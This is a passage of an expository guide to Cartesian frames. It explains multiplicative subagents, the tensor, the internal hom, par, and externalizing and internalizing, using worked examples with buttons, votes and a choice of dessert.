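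*Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a reference list for the sequence, gives six equivalent definitions of a multiplicative subagent, three of which do not use the tensor.

**By externalizing.** C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that

- C is equivalent to the frame with options X, environments Y × Z and entries f(x, y, z);
- D is equivalent to the frame with options X × Y, environments Z and entries f(x, y, z).

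The function f describes the whole situation without dividing it into agent and environment. In both C and D, X is on the agent's side and Z is on the environment's side. Y moves from the agent's side in D to the environment's side in C, and the name refers to this move.

In the button game, X contains Alice's two moves and Y contains Bob's. Z has a single element because nothing else is undecided. The function f gives 1 if neither of them presses and 0 otherwise. With Y on the agent's side, the matrix has four rows and one column, with entries 0, 0, 0 and 1. With Y on the environment's side, the same four entries form a two-by-two matrix, which is Alice's frame. Swapping X and Y gives Bob's frame.

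If Charlie has a button, Z contains his two moves, and f gives 1 only if none of the three people presses a button. Placing Y with the agent now produces the two-column tensor. Placing Y with the environment gives Alice a frame with two rows and four columns, which collapses to the frame she had before.

This version agrees with the definition by sub-tensors. Each element z of Z fills in one crossword grid, with f(x, y, z) in the cell for x and y. Keeping exactly these grids gives a sub-tensor, because every column of each member's frame appears in one of them. In the game with two buttons there is only one z, so the grid for "lost anyway" never arises. Conversely, given any sub-tensor, we can let X and Y be the members' options and Z the columns it keeps.

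**By currying.** The frame M, whose entries are options of the larger agent, may now have any number of columns instead of just one, but every option of the larger agent must appear in it somewhere. For Alice as a member of the pair, M is:

| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | both press | only Alice presses |
| Alice does not press | only Bob presses | neither presses |

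M contains all four of the team's options. Replacing each option with the world it leads to in the one-column frame gives Alice's frame. Garrabrant uses the same construction, with pairs of options as entries, to prove that both members are subagents of each of their sub-tensors.

Now suppose Bob has committed to pressing. M loses its right column, and Alice's frame contains only zeros. She is no longer a multiplicative subagent of the original pair, because "neither presses" doesn't appear in M. The two of them could still be a team, but their only options would be the two in which Bob presses.

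A member can have no influence on the team, even though M must contain every option. Let M have one row and four columns, with one of the team's options in each. M then describes someone who watches while others make all of the team's decisions. His frame has a single row, which collapses to (0, 1), the bystander's frame over these two worlds. He counts as a multiplicative subagent of the pair, and the pair is his sister. This agrees with the earlier result that a bystander can join any team without changing it, but it also means that the formal relation includes people we wouldn't normally describe as playing for the team.

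**As subagent and sub-environment.** Another definition uses only morphisms from the member's frame C to the team's frame D. It has two parts:

- For every environment e of C, some morphism (g, h) from C to D sends an environment of D to e.
- For every option b of D, some morphism (g, h) from C to D sends an option of C to b.

If the first condition holds, C is a subagent of D in the general sense, which also covers commitments. If the second condition holds, C is a sub-environment of D, which means D\* is a subagent of C\*. If both hold, C is a multiplicative subagent of D.

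In the game with two buttons, each of Bob's moves gives a suitable morphism. If he presses, g sends Alice's "press" to "both press" and her "do not press" to "only Bob presses", while h sends the team's only column to "Bob presses". If he doesn't press, g sends her moves to "only Alice presses" and "neither presses", and h sends the column to "Bob does not press". Together, the two morphisms reach both of Alice's columns and all four of the team's options.

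Alice is also no stronger than the pair. A team member is never stronger than the team if the others have at least one option, because fixing what the others do gives a morphism.

The game with Charlie illustrates the term "sub-environment". The pair's environment is Charlie, and Alice's environment is Bob and Charlie, so the pair's environment is part of Alice's, just as Alice is part of the pair. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative sub-environment of D. Their proof transposes both matrices in the externalizing definition, which swaps X and Z and leaves the definition otherwise unchanged. Additive subagents don't have this symmetry, because transposing the matrices turns a commitment into an assumption.

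Garrabrant and colleagues also list transitivity as a property of multiplicative subagents. If Alice is a member of the pair and the pair is a member of the trio with Charlie, then Alice is a member of the trio. Their example of the assistant, the sales department and the company depends on this property.

### What the members' frames leave open

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, summarised the whole sequence in his Alignment Newsletter. He illustrates teams with a similar game, in which Alice and Bob each decide whether to press a big red button, and the possible worlds differ only in whether anyone has pressed it. The team has complete control over the button, but in each member's frame, the environment can also press it. We know from the story that this environment is the other member, but the frames alone don't rule out a third person, Charlie, who might press it too. Shah concludes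 that the members' frames do not determine the team's frame.

He adds that a more detailed set of worlds would remove the ambiguity. Suppose each world records who has pressed, as AB, A, B or ε (nobody). The columns of Alice's frame are then (AB, B) and (A, ε), and those of Bob's are (AB, A) and (B, ε). AB is the only world that comes first in a column of both frames, so there is only one valid grid and one sub-tensor. If Charlie has a button, Alice's frame has four columns instead of two, because some of the records now include his initial. The tensor then has two columns, and we need both to recover her frame. With these worlds, we can tell from the members' frames whether Charlie is in the game, so the frames also determine the team.

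When the worlds are less detailed, Garrabrant uses the set C ⊠ D instead of a single frame. In the button example, this set contains the true frame whether or not Charlie has a button, and each of its elements describes a possible game.

The same is true in general, by the externalizing definition. If two people's frames both come from one function f, their team's frame is equivalent to a sub-tensor of their two frames, and every sub-tensor comes from such a function. The set of sub-tensors therefore contains exactly the teams that are compatible with the members' frames, but it doesn't show which one is the actual team.

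How much remains open varies a great deal. For Jack and Kate under majority rule, counting the selections of columns that pass the test gives:

| What a world records | Columns in the tensor | Possible selections | Sub-tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three votes | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Jack's vote, Kate's vote and whether there is a party | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| the number of votes for the party | 2 | 4 | 1 |
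| whether there is a party | 6 | 64 | 40 |

In the second row, a selection passes if it allows both a party and no party when only Jack votes for one, and likewise when only Kate does. This test removes nine of the 16 selections but still allows rules that make Jack or Kate a dictator. So whether Shah's remedy settles the question depends on which details we add to the worlds.

In the last row, the recovery condition excludes fewer than half of the selections. The two columns for majority rule, "both votes" and "at least one vote", together contain every word on both lists, so any selection that includes both columns passes. Of the 40 selections that pass, 16 include both columns, 10 include "both votes" but not "at least one vote", 10 include "at least one vote" but not "both votes", and 4 include neither.

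Many of these sub-tensors differ in ways that matter to the voters. Four of them have only two columns, which is the smallest possible number:

| What the party requires | Can the pair guarantee a party? | Can the pair prevent one? |
|---|---|---|
| both votes, or at least one (majority rule) | yes | yes |
| Jack's vote, or Kate's vote | yes | yes |
| both votes, or nothing | yes | no |
| at least one vote, or it never happens | no | yes |

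In the full tensor, with all six columns, the pair can neither guarantee nor prevent a party. So if we know only how each vote can affect the outcome from the voter's own position, we can't tell whether two voters who agree will get their way.

The tensor can still serve as a cautious estimate. Deleting columns never makes an agent weaker, so whatever the pair can ensure in the tensor, they can also ensure in every sub-tensor. For Alice and Bob, this establishes that they can destroy the Earth together, which either could have done alone, but not whether they can keep it safe. Because of Charlie's button, they can keep it safe in only one of their two sub-tensors.

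The ambiguity causes less trouble when we take a team apart than when we build one. When we check whether Alice is a member of a given team, we already have the team's frame and only have to find a sister for her. But to build the team from Alice's and Bob's frames, we have to find out who else has a button, or start with worlds that include this information.

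## A football team with one player missing

We already knew from the story that Alice's sister in the pair was Bob. With the internal hom, we look for the rest of a team using only two frames, C for one player and D for the whole team. The result is written C ⊸ D, where the symbol is pronounced "lollipop". *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes it as "D with a C-shaped hole in it".

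Garrabrant illustrates C ⊸ D with a football team that is missing one player. The agent is the rest of the team, and its environment consists of the missing player together with whatever the full team would have faced. In a player's own frame, her teammates are part of the environment instead.

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). The options of C ⊸ D are the morphisms (g, h) from C to D, and its environments are the pairs (a, f) in A × F. Together they produce the world

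g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f).

The missing player chooses an option a. The function g turns it into an option g(a) for the whole team, which, together with the team's surroundings f, determines the world. The function h describes the same events from the player's side by turning f into h(f), the column she faces given the surroundings and what the rest of the team is doing. For g and h to form a morphism, both descriptions must give the same world.

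### Building it from the tensor

We can construct the internal hom from the tensor and the dual:

C ⊸ D ≅ (C ⊗ D\*)\*

The options of D\* are the environments F of D, so the tensor C ⊗ D\* has the options A × F. Its environments are the morphisms from C to D, because D is the dual of D\*. Transposing the tensor's matrix makes these morphisms the options and A × F the environments, as the definition requires.

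nLab gives the same relation as a formula for the tensor, C ⊗ X ≅ (C ⊸ X\*)\*, and compares it to a rule of ordinary logic: "a and x" means the same as "not (if a, then not x)". The lollipop corresponds to "if … then" in this comparison. Since the tensor and the dual both respect biextensional equivalence, so does the internal hom, and we can merge duplicates before using it.

Two special cases follow from the formula:

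- 1 ⊸ D ≅ D, because 1 is the identity for the tensor and so (1 ⊗ D\*)\* is just D transposed twice. A team that loses a bystander is still the whole team.
- C ⊸ ⊥ ≅ C\*, because the dual of ⊥ is 1 and so (C ⊗ 1)\* is C\*. The agent of ⊥ chooses the world. If we take C's agent out of an agent that decides everything, we are left with C's environment.

Garrabrant finds the second case especially interesting because C ⊸ ⊥ could serve as an alternative definition of the dual.

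### Twelve morphisms, two moves

The example of the two people with buttons is small enough to count. Let C be Alice's frame, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and let D be the pair's one-column frame, with entries 0, 0, 0 and 1.

A morphism from C to D has to match the pair's only column with a column of Alice's frame, and then send each of her moves to an option of the pair that gives the same world:

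| Column of Alice's frame | Worlds if she presses, or does not | Places to send "press" | Places to send "do not press" | Morphisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob presses | 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Bob does not press | 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

That gives 9 + 3 = 12 morphisms, so C ⊸ D has 12 rows. It has two columns, because Alice has two moves and the pair has one environment:

| Alice ⊸ pair | Alice presses | Alice does not press |
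|---|---|---|
| each of the 9 morphisms | 0 | 0 |
| each of the 3 morphisms | 0 | 1 |

Merging the duplicates leaves two rows, (0, 0) and (0, 1), which is Bob's frame. Taking Alice out of the pair therefore leaves Bob.

Most of the twelve morphisms don't look like moves that Bob could make. For example, one sends Alice's "press" to "only Bob presses", as though her button had no effect. The definition allows this because the worlds don't record who pressed. If they record this as AB, A, B or ε, each of Alice's columns determines where both of her moves must go. Only two morphisms then remain, one for each of Bob's moves, and no merging is necessary.

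### The strongest possible partner

The internal hom doesn't always return the actual teammates. To see what it does return, take any third frame X = (P, Q, ∘). As nLab notes, the morphisms from C ⊗ X to D correspond one to one with the morphisms from X to C ⊸ D. nLab leaves the proof as an exercise, but for frames it is short. A morphism of either kind consists of the same three functions:

- from A × P to B, which turns an option of C and an option of X into an option of D;
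- from A × F to Q, which gives the column that X's agent faces;
- from P × F to E, which gives the column that C's agent faces.

In both cases, the three functions have to lead to the same world for every a, p and f.

The team C ⊗ X is no stronger than D exactly when X is no stronger than C ⊸ D. So C ⊸ D is the frame of the strongest partner that C's agent could have without the pair being stronger than D's agent, though the actual teammates may be weaker.

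Bob is already the strongest possible partner in the button example, but Kate isn't the strongest possible partner for Jack if the worlds record only whether there is a party. Under majority rule, Jack and Kate's team has two columns, one for each of Luke's votes, and three distinct rows, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where 1 means a party. Each of the strongest partner's options is a morphism from Jack's frame to the team's. It sends each of Jack's votes to a row, and switching his vote to "for" must never cancel the party. Six morphisms meet this condition, and Kate's two votes give only two of them. One of the other four sends both of Jack's votes to (1, 1), so the strongest partner can guarantee a party alone, which Kate can't do.

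With full records of the votes, the team's frame is the transpose of Luke's. Jack ⊸ team is therefore the transpose of the tensor of Jack and Luke, which is exactly Kate's frame.

Putting the player back may also not restore the team. If we take Alice out of the pair and then tensor her frame with what is left, we get the two-column frame that includes "lost anyway" instead of the original single-column frame. There is always a morphism from C ⊗ (C ⊸ D) to D, but the two frames may not be equivalent.

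Garrabrant and colleagues ask how much a larger agent's success depends on members whose values differ from its own. The internal hom is still useful here, because it gives an upper limit on what the teammates can ensure without the missing player. The columns of C ⊸ D include every option of the missing player, so anything its agent can ensure will hold whatever she does. If the strongest possible partner can't ensure a set S, the actual teammates can't either. In the button game, Alice ⊸ pair can't ensure {1}, so the pair can keep the Earth safe only with Alice's cooperation. In the vote, the limit is too high, because it allows for a partner who can ensure a party without Jack.

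### Receiving a promise and giving one

Committing and assuming, which we defined by deleting rows and columns, also have formulas that use the promise frame 1_S:

Assume^S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊗ C

Commit^S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊸ C

The first formula is the earlier result that an agent who teams up with a promise of S keeps only the columns that lie entirely in S. The second holds because a morphism from 1_S to C picks out a row of C that lies entirely in S, and that row determines the rest of the morphism, so there is exactly one morphism for each such row. The environments of 1_S ⊸ C are those of C, each paired with the promise frame's only option, so the result is C with only the rows that lie entirely in S.

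Garrabrant finds the second formula less intuitive than the first. He reads it as the agent of C with a hole that a promise that S happens would fill. Only an agent that always guarantees S can have this hole. With the tensor, the agent receives the promise from outside, while with the internal hom, she has to keep it herself.

The pair with the only two buttons can promise that the Earth will survive, but nobody else can promise them this, because nobody else has any influence on it. Let S = {1}, where 1 means that the Earth survives. The frame 1_S ⊸ D has one option, "neither presses", because that is the pair's only row without a 0. The frame 1_S ⊗ D has no columns, because the pair's only column contains three zeros.

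The correspondence between the tensor and the internal hom also lets us trade an assumption for a commitment. Taking X = 1_S gives a one-to-one match between

- the morphisms from Assume^S(C) to D, and
- the morphisms from C to Commit^S(D).

For S = {0}, the nine morphisms in the first line of the count illustrate both. If somebody promises Alice that the Earth will be lost, her frame has only the column "Bob presses", and there are nine morphisms from it to the pair's frame. If instead the pair commits to destroying the Earth, it keeps three options, and there are again 3 × 3 = 9 ways to map Alice's two moves to them.

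The formula for committing also shows why we shouldn't treat every weaker agent as a missing player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Alice who is bound to cooperate has the promise frame for {0, 2}. Removing her from the uncommitted Alice gives the row (2, 0), which is the frame we removed, rather than the Alice who defects. Brothers in a sum make up a larger agent by being alternatives, whereas the internal hom is used to find partners.

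### Joining two environments

The last of the binary operations is par, written ⅋. It is the dual of the tensor:

C ⅋ D = (C\* ⊗ D\*)\*

Par makes a team of two frames' environments, as the tensor does with their agents. The environments of C ⅋ D are the pairs in E × F. Its options are the morphisms from C\* to D, which are pairs of functions g from E to B and h from F to A such that g(e) ⋆ f = h(f) · e. The internal hom is a special case of par, since C ⊸ D ≅ C\* ⅋ D.

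Par's algebraic properties follow from those of the tensor. It is commutative and associative, has identity ⊥ instead of 1, and distributes over the product instead of the sum. It is harder to interpret in terms of agents, and *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* includes it mainly for completeness.

For Alice and Bob, with worlds that record only whether the Earth survives, par gives a matrix with two rows and four columns. Each column combines what Alice's frame says about Bob with what Bob's frame says about Alice:

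| Alice ⅋ Bob | both press | only Bob presses | only Alice presses | neither presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press in every case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| press only as the column says | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each button frame equals its own transpose, so this is the transpose of the tensor of Alice and Bob. Merging the duplicate columns gives the frame of a single person with a button.

An ordinary person with an umbrella gives a very different result. Let U be the frame in which she doesn't know the weather, with the rows (ur, us) for carrying an umbrella and (nr, ns) for leaving it at home. Each column of U ⅋ U pairs the weather from one environment with the weather from another, so one of the four columns pairs rain with sun. In that column, an option would have to give a world that is both rainy and sunny. None of the four worlds is both, so there are no options. The matrix has four columns and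 no rows, and it is equivalent to 0.

This is the earlier result about overlapping agents, applied to environments. Any fact determined outside both agents belongs to both environments, so it makes them overlap. Par is useful only if the two agents together cover every fact included in the worlds.

More detailed button worlds, which record who pressed, illustrate this requirement. If only Alice and Bob have buttons, each is the other's whole environment, so their two environments together decide every recorded fact. Par then gives a single row with the entries AB, B, A and ε, which is the bystander's frame. If Charlie also has a button and the worlds record what he does, his move is part of both their environments. Alice's environment can have him press while Bob's has him refrain, so par has no options.

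Garrabrant expected to use par rarely because simple examples tend to involve small agents in a large environment. Two such agents can easily be separate, as the tensor requires, but together they hardly ever cover everything, which par requires.

### Roles in an organisation

A commenter on *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* suggested reading the internal hom as a role, meaning a place in a process that a compatible agent can fill. The commenter wanted to model roles with frames because organisations rely on roles to coordinate people, but found that the internal hom gives only a hole in one specific frame, not a role that exists independently of that frame. Attempts to compose roles also all seemed to end in null, the frame with no options and no environments.

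The first problem is that C ⊸ D, by definition, depends on both the player and the team. "Goalkeeper" is the same role in many teams, but the internal hom has a separate frame for each team and each shape of player.

It also has an odd standard for who is compatible, because it sets a maximum strength for applicants, where employers usually set a minimum. If a different agent, with frame C′, wants to fill a place with the shape of C, a morphism from C′ to C provides the interface. That morphism exists only if C's agent is at least as strong as the newcomer. The driver with two roads can fill a place made for the driver with three, but the driver with three can't fill a place made for the driver with two, because the country road would have nothing to map to.

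For the second problem, another comment in the discussion contains a partial answer. For any three frames C, D and K, there is a morphism

from (C ⊸ D) ⊗ (D ⊸ K) to C ⊸ K.

Joining an interface from C to D with an interface from D to K gives an interface from C to K. If C is a worker, D a department and K a company, then the rest of the department and the rest of the company can together act as the company without that worker.

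To check that this is a morphism, let K = (P, Q, ∘). An option of the tensor consists of a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a morphism (g′, h′) from D to K, and we send it to their composition. In the other direction, an environment of C ⊸ K is a pair (a, q), with a worker's option a and a company environment q. It has to supply an environment for each half of the tensor:

- The rest of the department faces (a, h′(q)): the worker's option, and the surroundings that the department gets from the company.
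- The rest of the company faces (g(a), q): the department's option, and the company's own surroundings.

Both halves produce the world g(a) ⋆ h′(q). The composition produces g′(g(a)) ∘ q, which is the same world because (g′, h′) is a morphism.

Nested roles needn't end in a contradiction. If the worker has at least one option and the company at least one environment, C ⊸ K has a column, and the backward function turns it into a column of the tensor. The tensor also has an option if there is at least one interface at each level. Composition can still remove influence. If D is a frame whose only entry is 0, the worker's choices cannot affect K through D, even if a direct interface from C to K would let them.

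The comment doesn't describe the experiments that led to null, so we can't tell what went wrong in them. But roles that overlap do cause trouble. Leaving two places open in D, one for C and one for X, is the same as leaving one place for their tensor:

C ⊸ (X ⊸ D) ≅ (C ⊗ X) ⊸ D

Suppose the worlds record who pressed, and we try to take Alice out of the pair twice. The tensor of Alice with herself has no environments, so the resulting frame has environments but no options. This makes it equivalent to 0 rather than null, but it is just as useless as null for describing an organisation.

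If the worlds record only whether the Earth survives, two roles that don't overlap can also give a misleading result. Removing Alice from the pair leaves Bob, but then removing Bob gives Bob ⊸ Bob, which is equivalent to the frame of another person with a button, when it should leave a bystander. This happens because, by the formula, the place left open has the shape of the tensor of Alice and Bob, which includes the column "lost anyway". A third person with a button can join that team without making it any stronger. Removing the true pair in one step does leave a bystander, and so does removing Alice and then Bob when the worlds record who pressed.

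## Alice, Bob and the choice of dessert

The internal hom takes a player out of a team, but it needs two frames, one for the player and one for the team. Externalizing and internalizing need only one frame. They split a choice into two steps and move one step across the boundary between agent and environment.

A dessert will serve as the test case. Garrabrant uses it to show that two different frames can each contain the other as a subagent. Alice and Bob are a team with Alice as the leader. She can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide, and the worlds record only which dessert they get, c for cake or p for pie:

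| Alice | Bob chooses cake | Bob chooses pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | c | c |
| pie | p | p |
| let Bob decide | c | p |

Bob always makes a choice, but it only matters in the bottom row. Alice doesn't know his choice when she decides.

### Splitting a choice into two steps

A partition of a set divides it into non-empty parts, with each element in exactly one part. If X is a partition of Y, then Y/X is the set of functions q from X to Y that pick one element from each part, meaning q(x) is in x for every part x. For example, if X divides five elements into a part of two and a part of three, Y/X contains 2 × 3 = 6 functions.

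This lets us describe choosing an element as two steps, first choosing a part and then choosing an element of that part. A function in Y/X specifies in advance which element to choose from each part, including the parts not chosen in the first step.

Let C = (A, E, ·), let B be a partition of the options A, and let F be a partition of the environments E. There are two ways to externalize and two ways to internalize:

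| Operation | Options | Environments | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|---|
| External^B(C) | A/B | B × E | q and (b, e) give q(b) · e |
| External^/B(C) | B | A/B × E | b and (q, e) give q(b) · e |
| Internal^F(C) | F × A | E/F | (f, a) and q give a · q(f) |
| Internal^/F(C) | E/F × A | F | (q, a) and f give a · q(f) |

External^B, or "externalizing B", moves the choice of a part to the environment and leaves the agent with the choice within each part. External^/B, or "externalizing mod B", leaves the agent with the choice of a part and moves the choice within each part to the environment. Internalizing moves part of the environment's choice to the agent. It is the dual of externalizing, so we can internalize F by transposing its matrix, externalizing the result and transposing back.

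Garrabrant and colleagues interpret B and A/B as the two members of a team. Player 1 narrows the team's action down to one part, and Player 2 has a function that picks an action from whichever part Player 1 chooses. Player 2's choice can therefore depend on Player 1's.

### Bob joins the agent

Alice's environments are Bob's two choices. If F puts each of them in a part of its own, only one function picks an element from each part, so Internal^F gives a frame with a single column. It has 2 × 3 = 6 options:

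| Bob's choice | Alice's choice | Dessert |
|---|---|---|
| cake | cake | c |
| cake | pie | p |
| cake | let Bob decide | c |
| pie | cake | c |
| pie | pie | p |
| pie | let Bob decide | p |

Merging the duplicates leaves two rows, c and p. This is the frame of Alice and Bob as a pair. It is also ⊥ over these two worlds, the frame whose agent chooses the world. The result is correct because nothing outside the pair affects the dessert.

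The other variant gives the same six options if we start from the opposite partition. Suppose F puts both of Bob's choices into one part. Then there is only one part to choose, so Internal^F leaves Alice's frame unchanged. Bob's whole choice is within that part, so Internal^/F moves all of it to the agent.

### Bob leaves again

To take Bob out again, let B divide the six options by Bob's choice, into two parts of three. After we externalize B, the remaining agent has 3² = 9 policies, each of which specifies one of Alice's three choices for each of Bob's two. Many of these policies have the same results, and only four different rows remain:

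| | Bob chooses cake | Bob chooses pie | Policies with this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cake | c | c | 2 |
| always pie | p | p | 2 |
| the same as Bob | c | p | 4 |
| the opposite of Bob | p | c | 1 |

Alice started with only the first three of these rows. She needs to know Bob's choice to carry out the fourth. In the original frame, she could make the dessert depend on his choice only by letting him decide. Moving Bob into the agent and out again lets her see his choice and respond to it.

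Garrabrant and colleagues introduce internalizing as "the inverse operation" to externalizing. It moves choices in the opposite direction, but the extra row shows that the two operations don't undo each other. The change can't be detected from what Alice can ensure alone, because she can guarantee either dessert both before and after.

The other variant, External^/B, keeps Bob's side. The agent now has Bob's two choices as options, and Alice's nine policies become the environment. After merging duplicates, the matrix is the transpose of the one above:

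| | always cake | always pie | the same as Bob | the opposite of Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob chooses cake | c | p | c | p |
| Bob chooses pie | c | p | p | c |

Bob can't guarantee either dessert, since Alice may overrule him or do the opposite of what he wants. Garrabrant proves that the frames from the two variants are always sisters in the original frame. Here the sisters are Bob and an Alice who can see his choice, and together they make up the pair.

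We can get the original Alice back by dividing the six options by her choice instead of Bob's. This gives three parts of two options each. If we externalize mod this partition, the agent keeps Alice's three choices, and the environment consists of 2³ = 8 functions that specify Bob's choice for each of hers. Bob can now respond to Alice, but this gives him no more influence, because his choice has an effect only if she lets him decide. The eight columns therefore reduce to two, which gives the matrix at the start of this case.

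In each of the four operations, the second step can depend on the first, so the result depends on which side takes which step:

| Operation | Whose choice we split | Who chooses the part | Who chooses within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalizing B | the agent's | environment | agent |
| Externalizing mod B | the agent's | agent | environment |
| Internalizing F | the environment's | agent | environment |
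| Internalizing mod F | the environment's | environment | agent |

### Moves that nobody sees

The dessert example is a lenient test because Bob could not use what he learned about Alice's choice, whereas both players in the prisoner's dilemma could use such information. If we internalize Bob's move, Alice and Bob together have four options and the frame has one column, with payoffs to Alice of 2, 0, 3 and 1.

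If we divide these options by Bob's move and externalize, Alice has four policies, including "copy Bob" and "do the opposite of Bob". This is the matrix we got by splitting her game with two assumptions and taking the product. If we instead divide the options by her own move and externalize mod that partition, we get a matrix with two rows and four columns. In one column Bob copies her, and in another he does the opposite. This matrix is the sum of the two committed Alices.

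So one route produces a game in which Alice sees Bob's move, and the other produces a game in which Bob sees hers. Neither is the prisoner's dilemma, where the moves are secret. No other partition gives back Alice's original two-by-two frame either. Four options have 15 partitions, and externalizing them in either way gives matrices of six shapes: 4 × 1, 1 × 4, 4 × 2, 2 × 4, 3 × 2 and 2 × 3. All four payoffs differ, so no rows or columns merge to reduce any of these matrices to two-by-two.

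The original Alice is still a multiplicative subagent of the pair. The definition by three sets X, Y and Z gives Alice one set of moves and Bob another, and neither player's move depends on the other's. The operations also produce multiplicative subagents, but only ones in which one side can respond to the other, so they don't produce every member of a team.

Internalizing can also add spurious environments. Take Jack's frame from the vote, with full records of who votes for the party, and divide its four columns by Kate's vote. Internalizing this partition puts Kate's vote on Jack's side and gives the two of them four options. But it also gives four columns instead of two, because each column is a function that specifies Luke's vote for each of Kate's:

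| Jack and Kate | Luke votes against | Luke votes for | Luke copies Kate | Luke opposes Kate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both for | JK | JKL | JKL | JK |
| only Jack for | J | JL | J | JL |
| only Kate for | K | KL | KL | K |
| both against | ε | L | ε | L |

The three people vote simultaneously, so Luke can't do what the last two columns describe. The tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames contained only the first two columns because, in Kate's frame, changing her vote never changes Luke's. Jack's frame alone doesn't contain this information.

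### Partitions of worlds

We externalized Bob's choice using the matrix with six options. If we had merged the duplicate options first, Alice and Bob together would have had only two options, cake and pie, and no partition of those could have separated Bob's choice from Alice's. Externalizing a partition of the options can therefore give different results for equivalent frames, depending on which duplicates we keep.

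Garrabrant's solution is to start from a partition V of the worlds, which applies to every frame over W. Let v(w) be the part of V that contains the world w. The definitions are:

- External^V(C) and External^/V(C) use the partition of A that puts two options a and a′ in the same part if v(a · e) = v(a′ · e) for every environment e.
- Internal^V(C) and Internal^/V(C) use the partition of E that puts two environments e and e′ in the same part if v(a · e) = v(a · e′) for every option a.

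He proves that with these definitions equivalent frames always have equivalent results. But we can move a choice only if the worlds record it. Suppose V separates c from p. The pair's six options then fall into two parts according to the dessert, and externalizing V again gives nine policies and two columns. This time every policy has the row (c, p), because the environment has already chosen the dessert, so the remaining agent can't affect which world results.

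To externalize Bob's choice, we need worlds that record it. Let a small letter stand for the dessert they get and a capital for the one Bob chooses:

| Alice | Bob chooses cake | Bob chooses pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | cC | cP |
| pie | pC | pP |
| let Bob decide | cC | pP |

Let V divide these four worlds by the capital letter. Internalizing V gives the pair six options, as before. Externalizing V then gives the nine policies and four distinct rows, including "the opposite of Bob" (pC, cP).

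The person with an umbrella who doesn't know the weather gains the same ability. Let V divide her four worlds into rainy and sunny ones. Externalizing V alone leaves her frame unchanged. In any given environment, her two options lead to the same weather, so they form a single part and there is no choice of part to move to the environment. If we internalize V first, she controls the weather. Externalizing V then returns that control to the environment, and her frame becomes the product of the rain frame and the sun frame.

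A commenter on Garrabrant's post proposed that an agent can always observe V once we externalize it. Garrabrant answered with the umbrella example, where externalizing changes nothing and the agent still can't see the rain. The claim becomes true if we internalize V first, and this gives another definition of observation. For a partition V with finitely many parts, an agent with at least one option can observe V exactly when internalizing V and then externalizing it gives a frame equivalent to the original, or C ≃ External^V(Internal^V(C)).

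The two operations fail to be inverses exactly when the agent lacks information about V that the round trip would supply. Alice gained a row because she couldn't see Bob's choice. A second round trip would add no more rows, because after the first she can see his choice.

### Repeating an operation

All four operations are idempotent, so applying one again with the same V changes nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that once a choice is external, there is nothing left to externalize. Idempotence makes sense only for partitions of worlds, because after we externalize a partition B of the options, the agent's options are policies, and B doesn't partition a set of policies.

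Garrabrant's proof identifies a property that each operation produces and shows that frames with this property stay the same:

| Operation | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| External^V | In each environment, all options lead to the same part of V. |
| External^/V | Any two options lead to different parts of V in some environment. |
| Internal^V | For each option, all environments lead to the same part of V. |
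| Internal^/V | Any two environments lead to different parts of V for some option. |

The first line means that the agent has lost all influence over V, though she may still influence other things. For example, after we externalize the weather, the person with the umbrella still decides whether to carry it. The third line means that the environment has lost all influence over V.

The proof for External^V originally had a gap, which another commenter found. Garrabrant had claimed that if an agent has no influence over V, externalizing V leaves her frame unchanged. This fails for an agent with no options. The empty set has one partition, which has no parts, and exactly one function, the empty function, picks an element from each part. Externalizing therefore turns 0 into ⊤, which has one option and no environments, so the weakest agent becomes the strongest. Garrabrant added the condition that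 the agent has at least one option. External^V is still idempotent, because every frame it produces meets this condition. The definition of observation makes an exception for agents without options for the same reason.

In a comment on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Ramana Kumar found a more substantial error in the claim that the agent of a sum controls exactly those sets that the agent of at least one part controls. His counterexample uses two frames with two options and two environments each, but one option and one environment in each are enough. An agent who can only have cake controls nothing, and the same is true of one who can only have pie. The sum of their frames has the rows c and p, and its agent controls which dessert it is. Garrabrant's test for control, which uses the sum of two promise frames, already contains a counterexample of the same kind.

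### Each a subagent of the other

Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the pair. Let X be the set of her three choices, Y the set of Bob's two, and Z a set with one element, because nothing else is undecided. Putting Y on the agent's side gives the six options that reduce to c and p, and putting it on the environment's side gives Alice's frame.

The pair's frame is also an additive subagent of Alice. If she commits to not letting Bob decide, her frame loses its bottom row and its two columns become duplicates. Merging them leaves one column with the entries c and p, which is the pair's frame.

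Garrabrant writes C ⋈ D when C and D are subagents of each other in the general sense, which covers both kinds of subagent. There are two morphisms from Alice's frame to the pair's, one for each of Bob's choices, and together they reach both of her columns. There is one morphism from the pair's frame to Alice's, which sends cake to "cake" and pie to "pie" and reaches the pair's only column.

The frames are still not equivalent, since Alice's matrix has three different rows and the pair's has two. Neither kind of subagent relation holds in both directions. Alice isn't an additive subagent of the pair, because deleting rows from a one-column matrix can't produce two different columns. The pair isn't a multiplicative subagent of Alice, because the pair has no option corresponding to "let Bob decide".

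So a "subagent" isn't always something smaller. Alice can have either dessert without Bob's help, and he can play his part in the team only if she lets him. The same holds for any agent who can ensure any given world in W. Such an agent can commit to the rows that guarantee one world each, which gives ⊥, and every frame over W is a subagent of ⊥. But neither of the two people with buttons can keep the Earth safe alone, so the pair is not a subagent of either member.

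It also matters that the worlds record only the dessert. If they also record Bob's choice, the pair can ensure {cC} but Alice can't, because she has no way to make Bob choose cake. Alice is then a subagent of the pair, but the pair is no longer a subagent of Alice.

### Coins and infinite matrices

Garrabrant compares the bottom row of Alice's frame to a mixed strategy in game theory, where a player chooses between actions at random. In each column, "let Bob decide" agrees with either "cake" or "pie". Bob works like a random bit that the environment can't see. We could replace him with a coin without changing the matrix.

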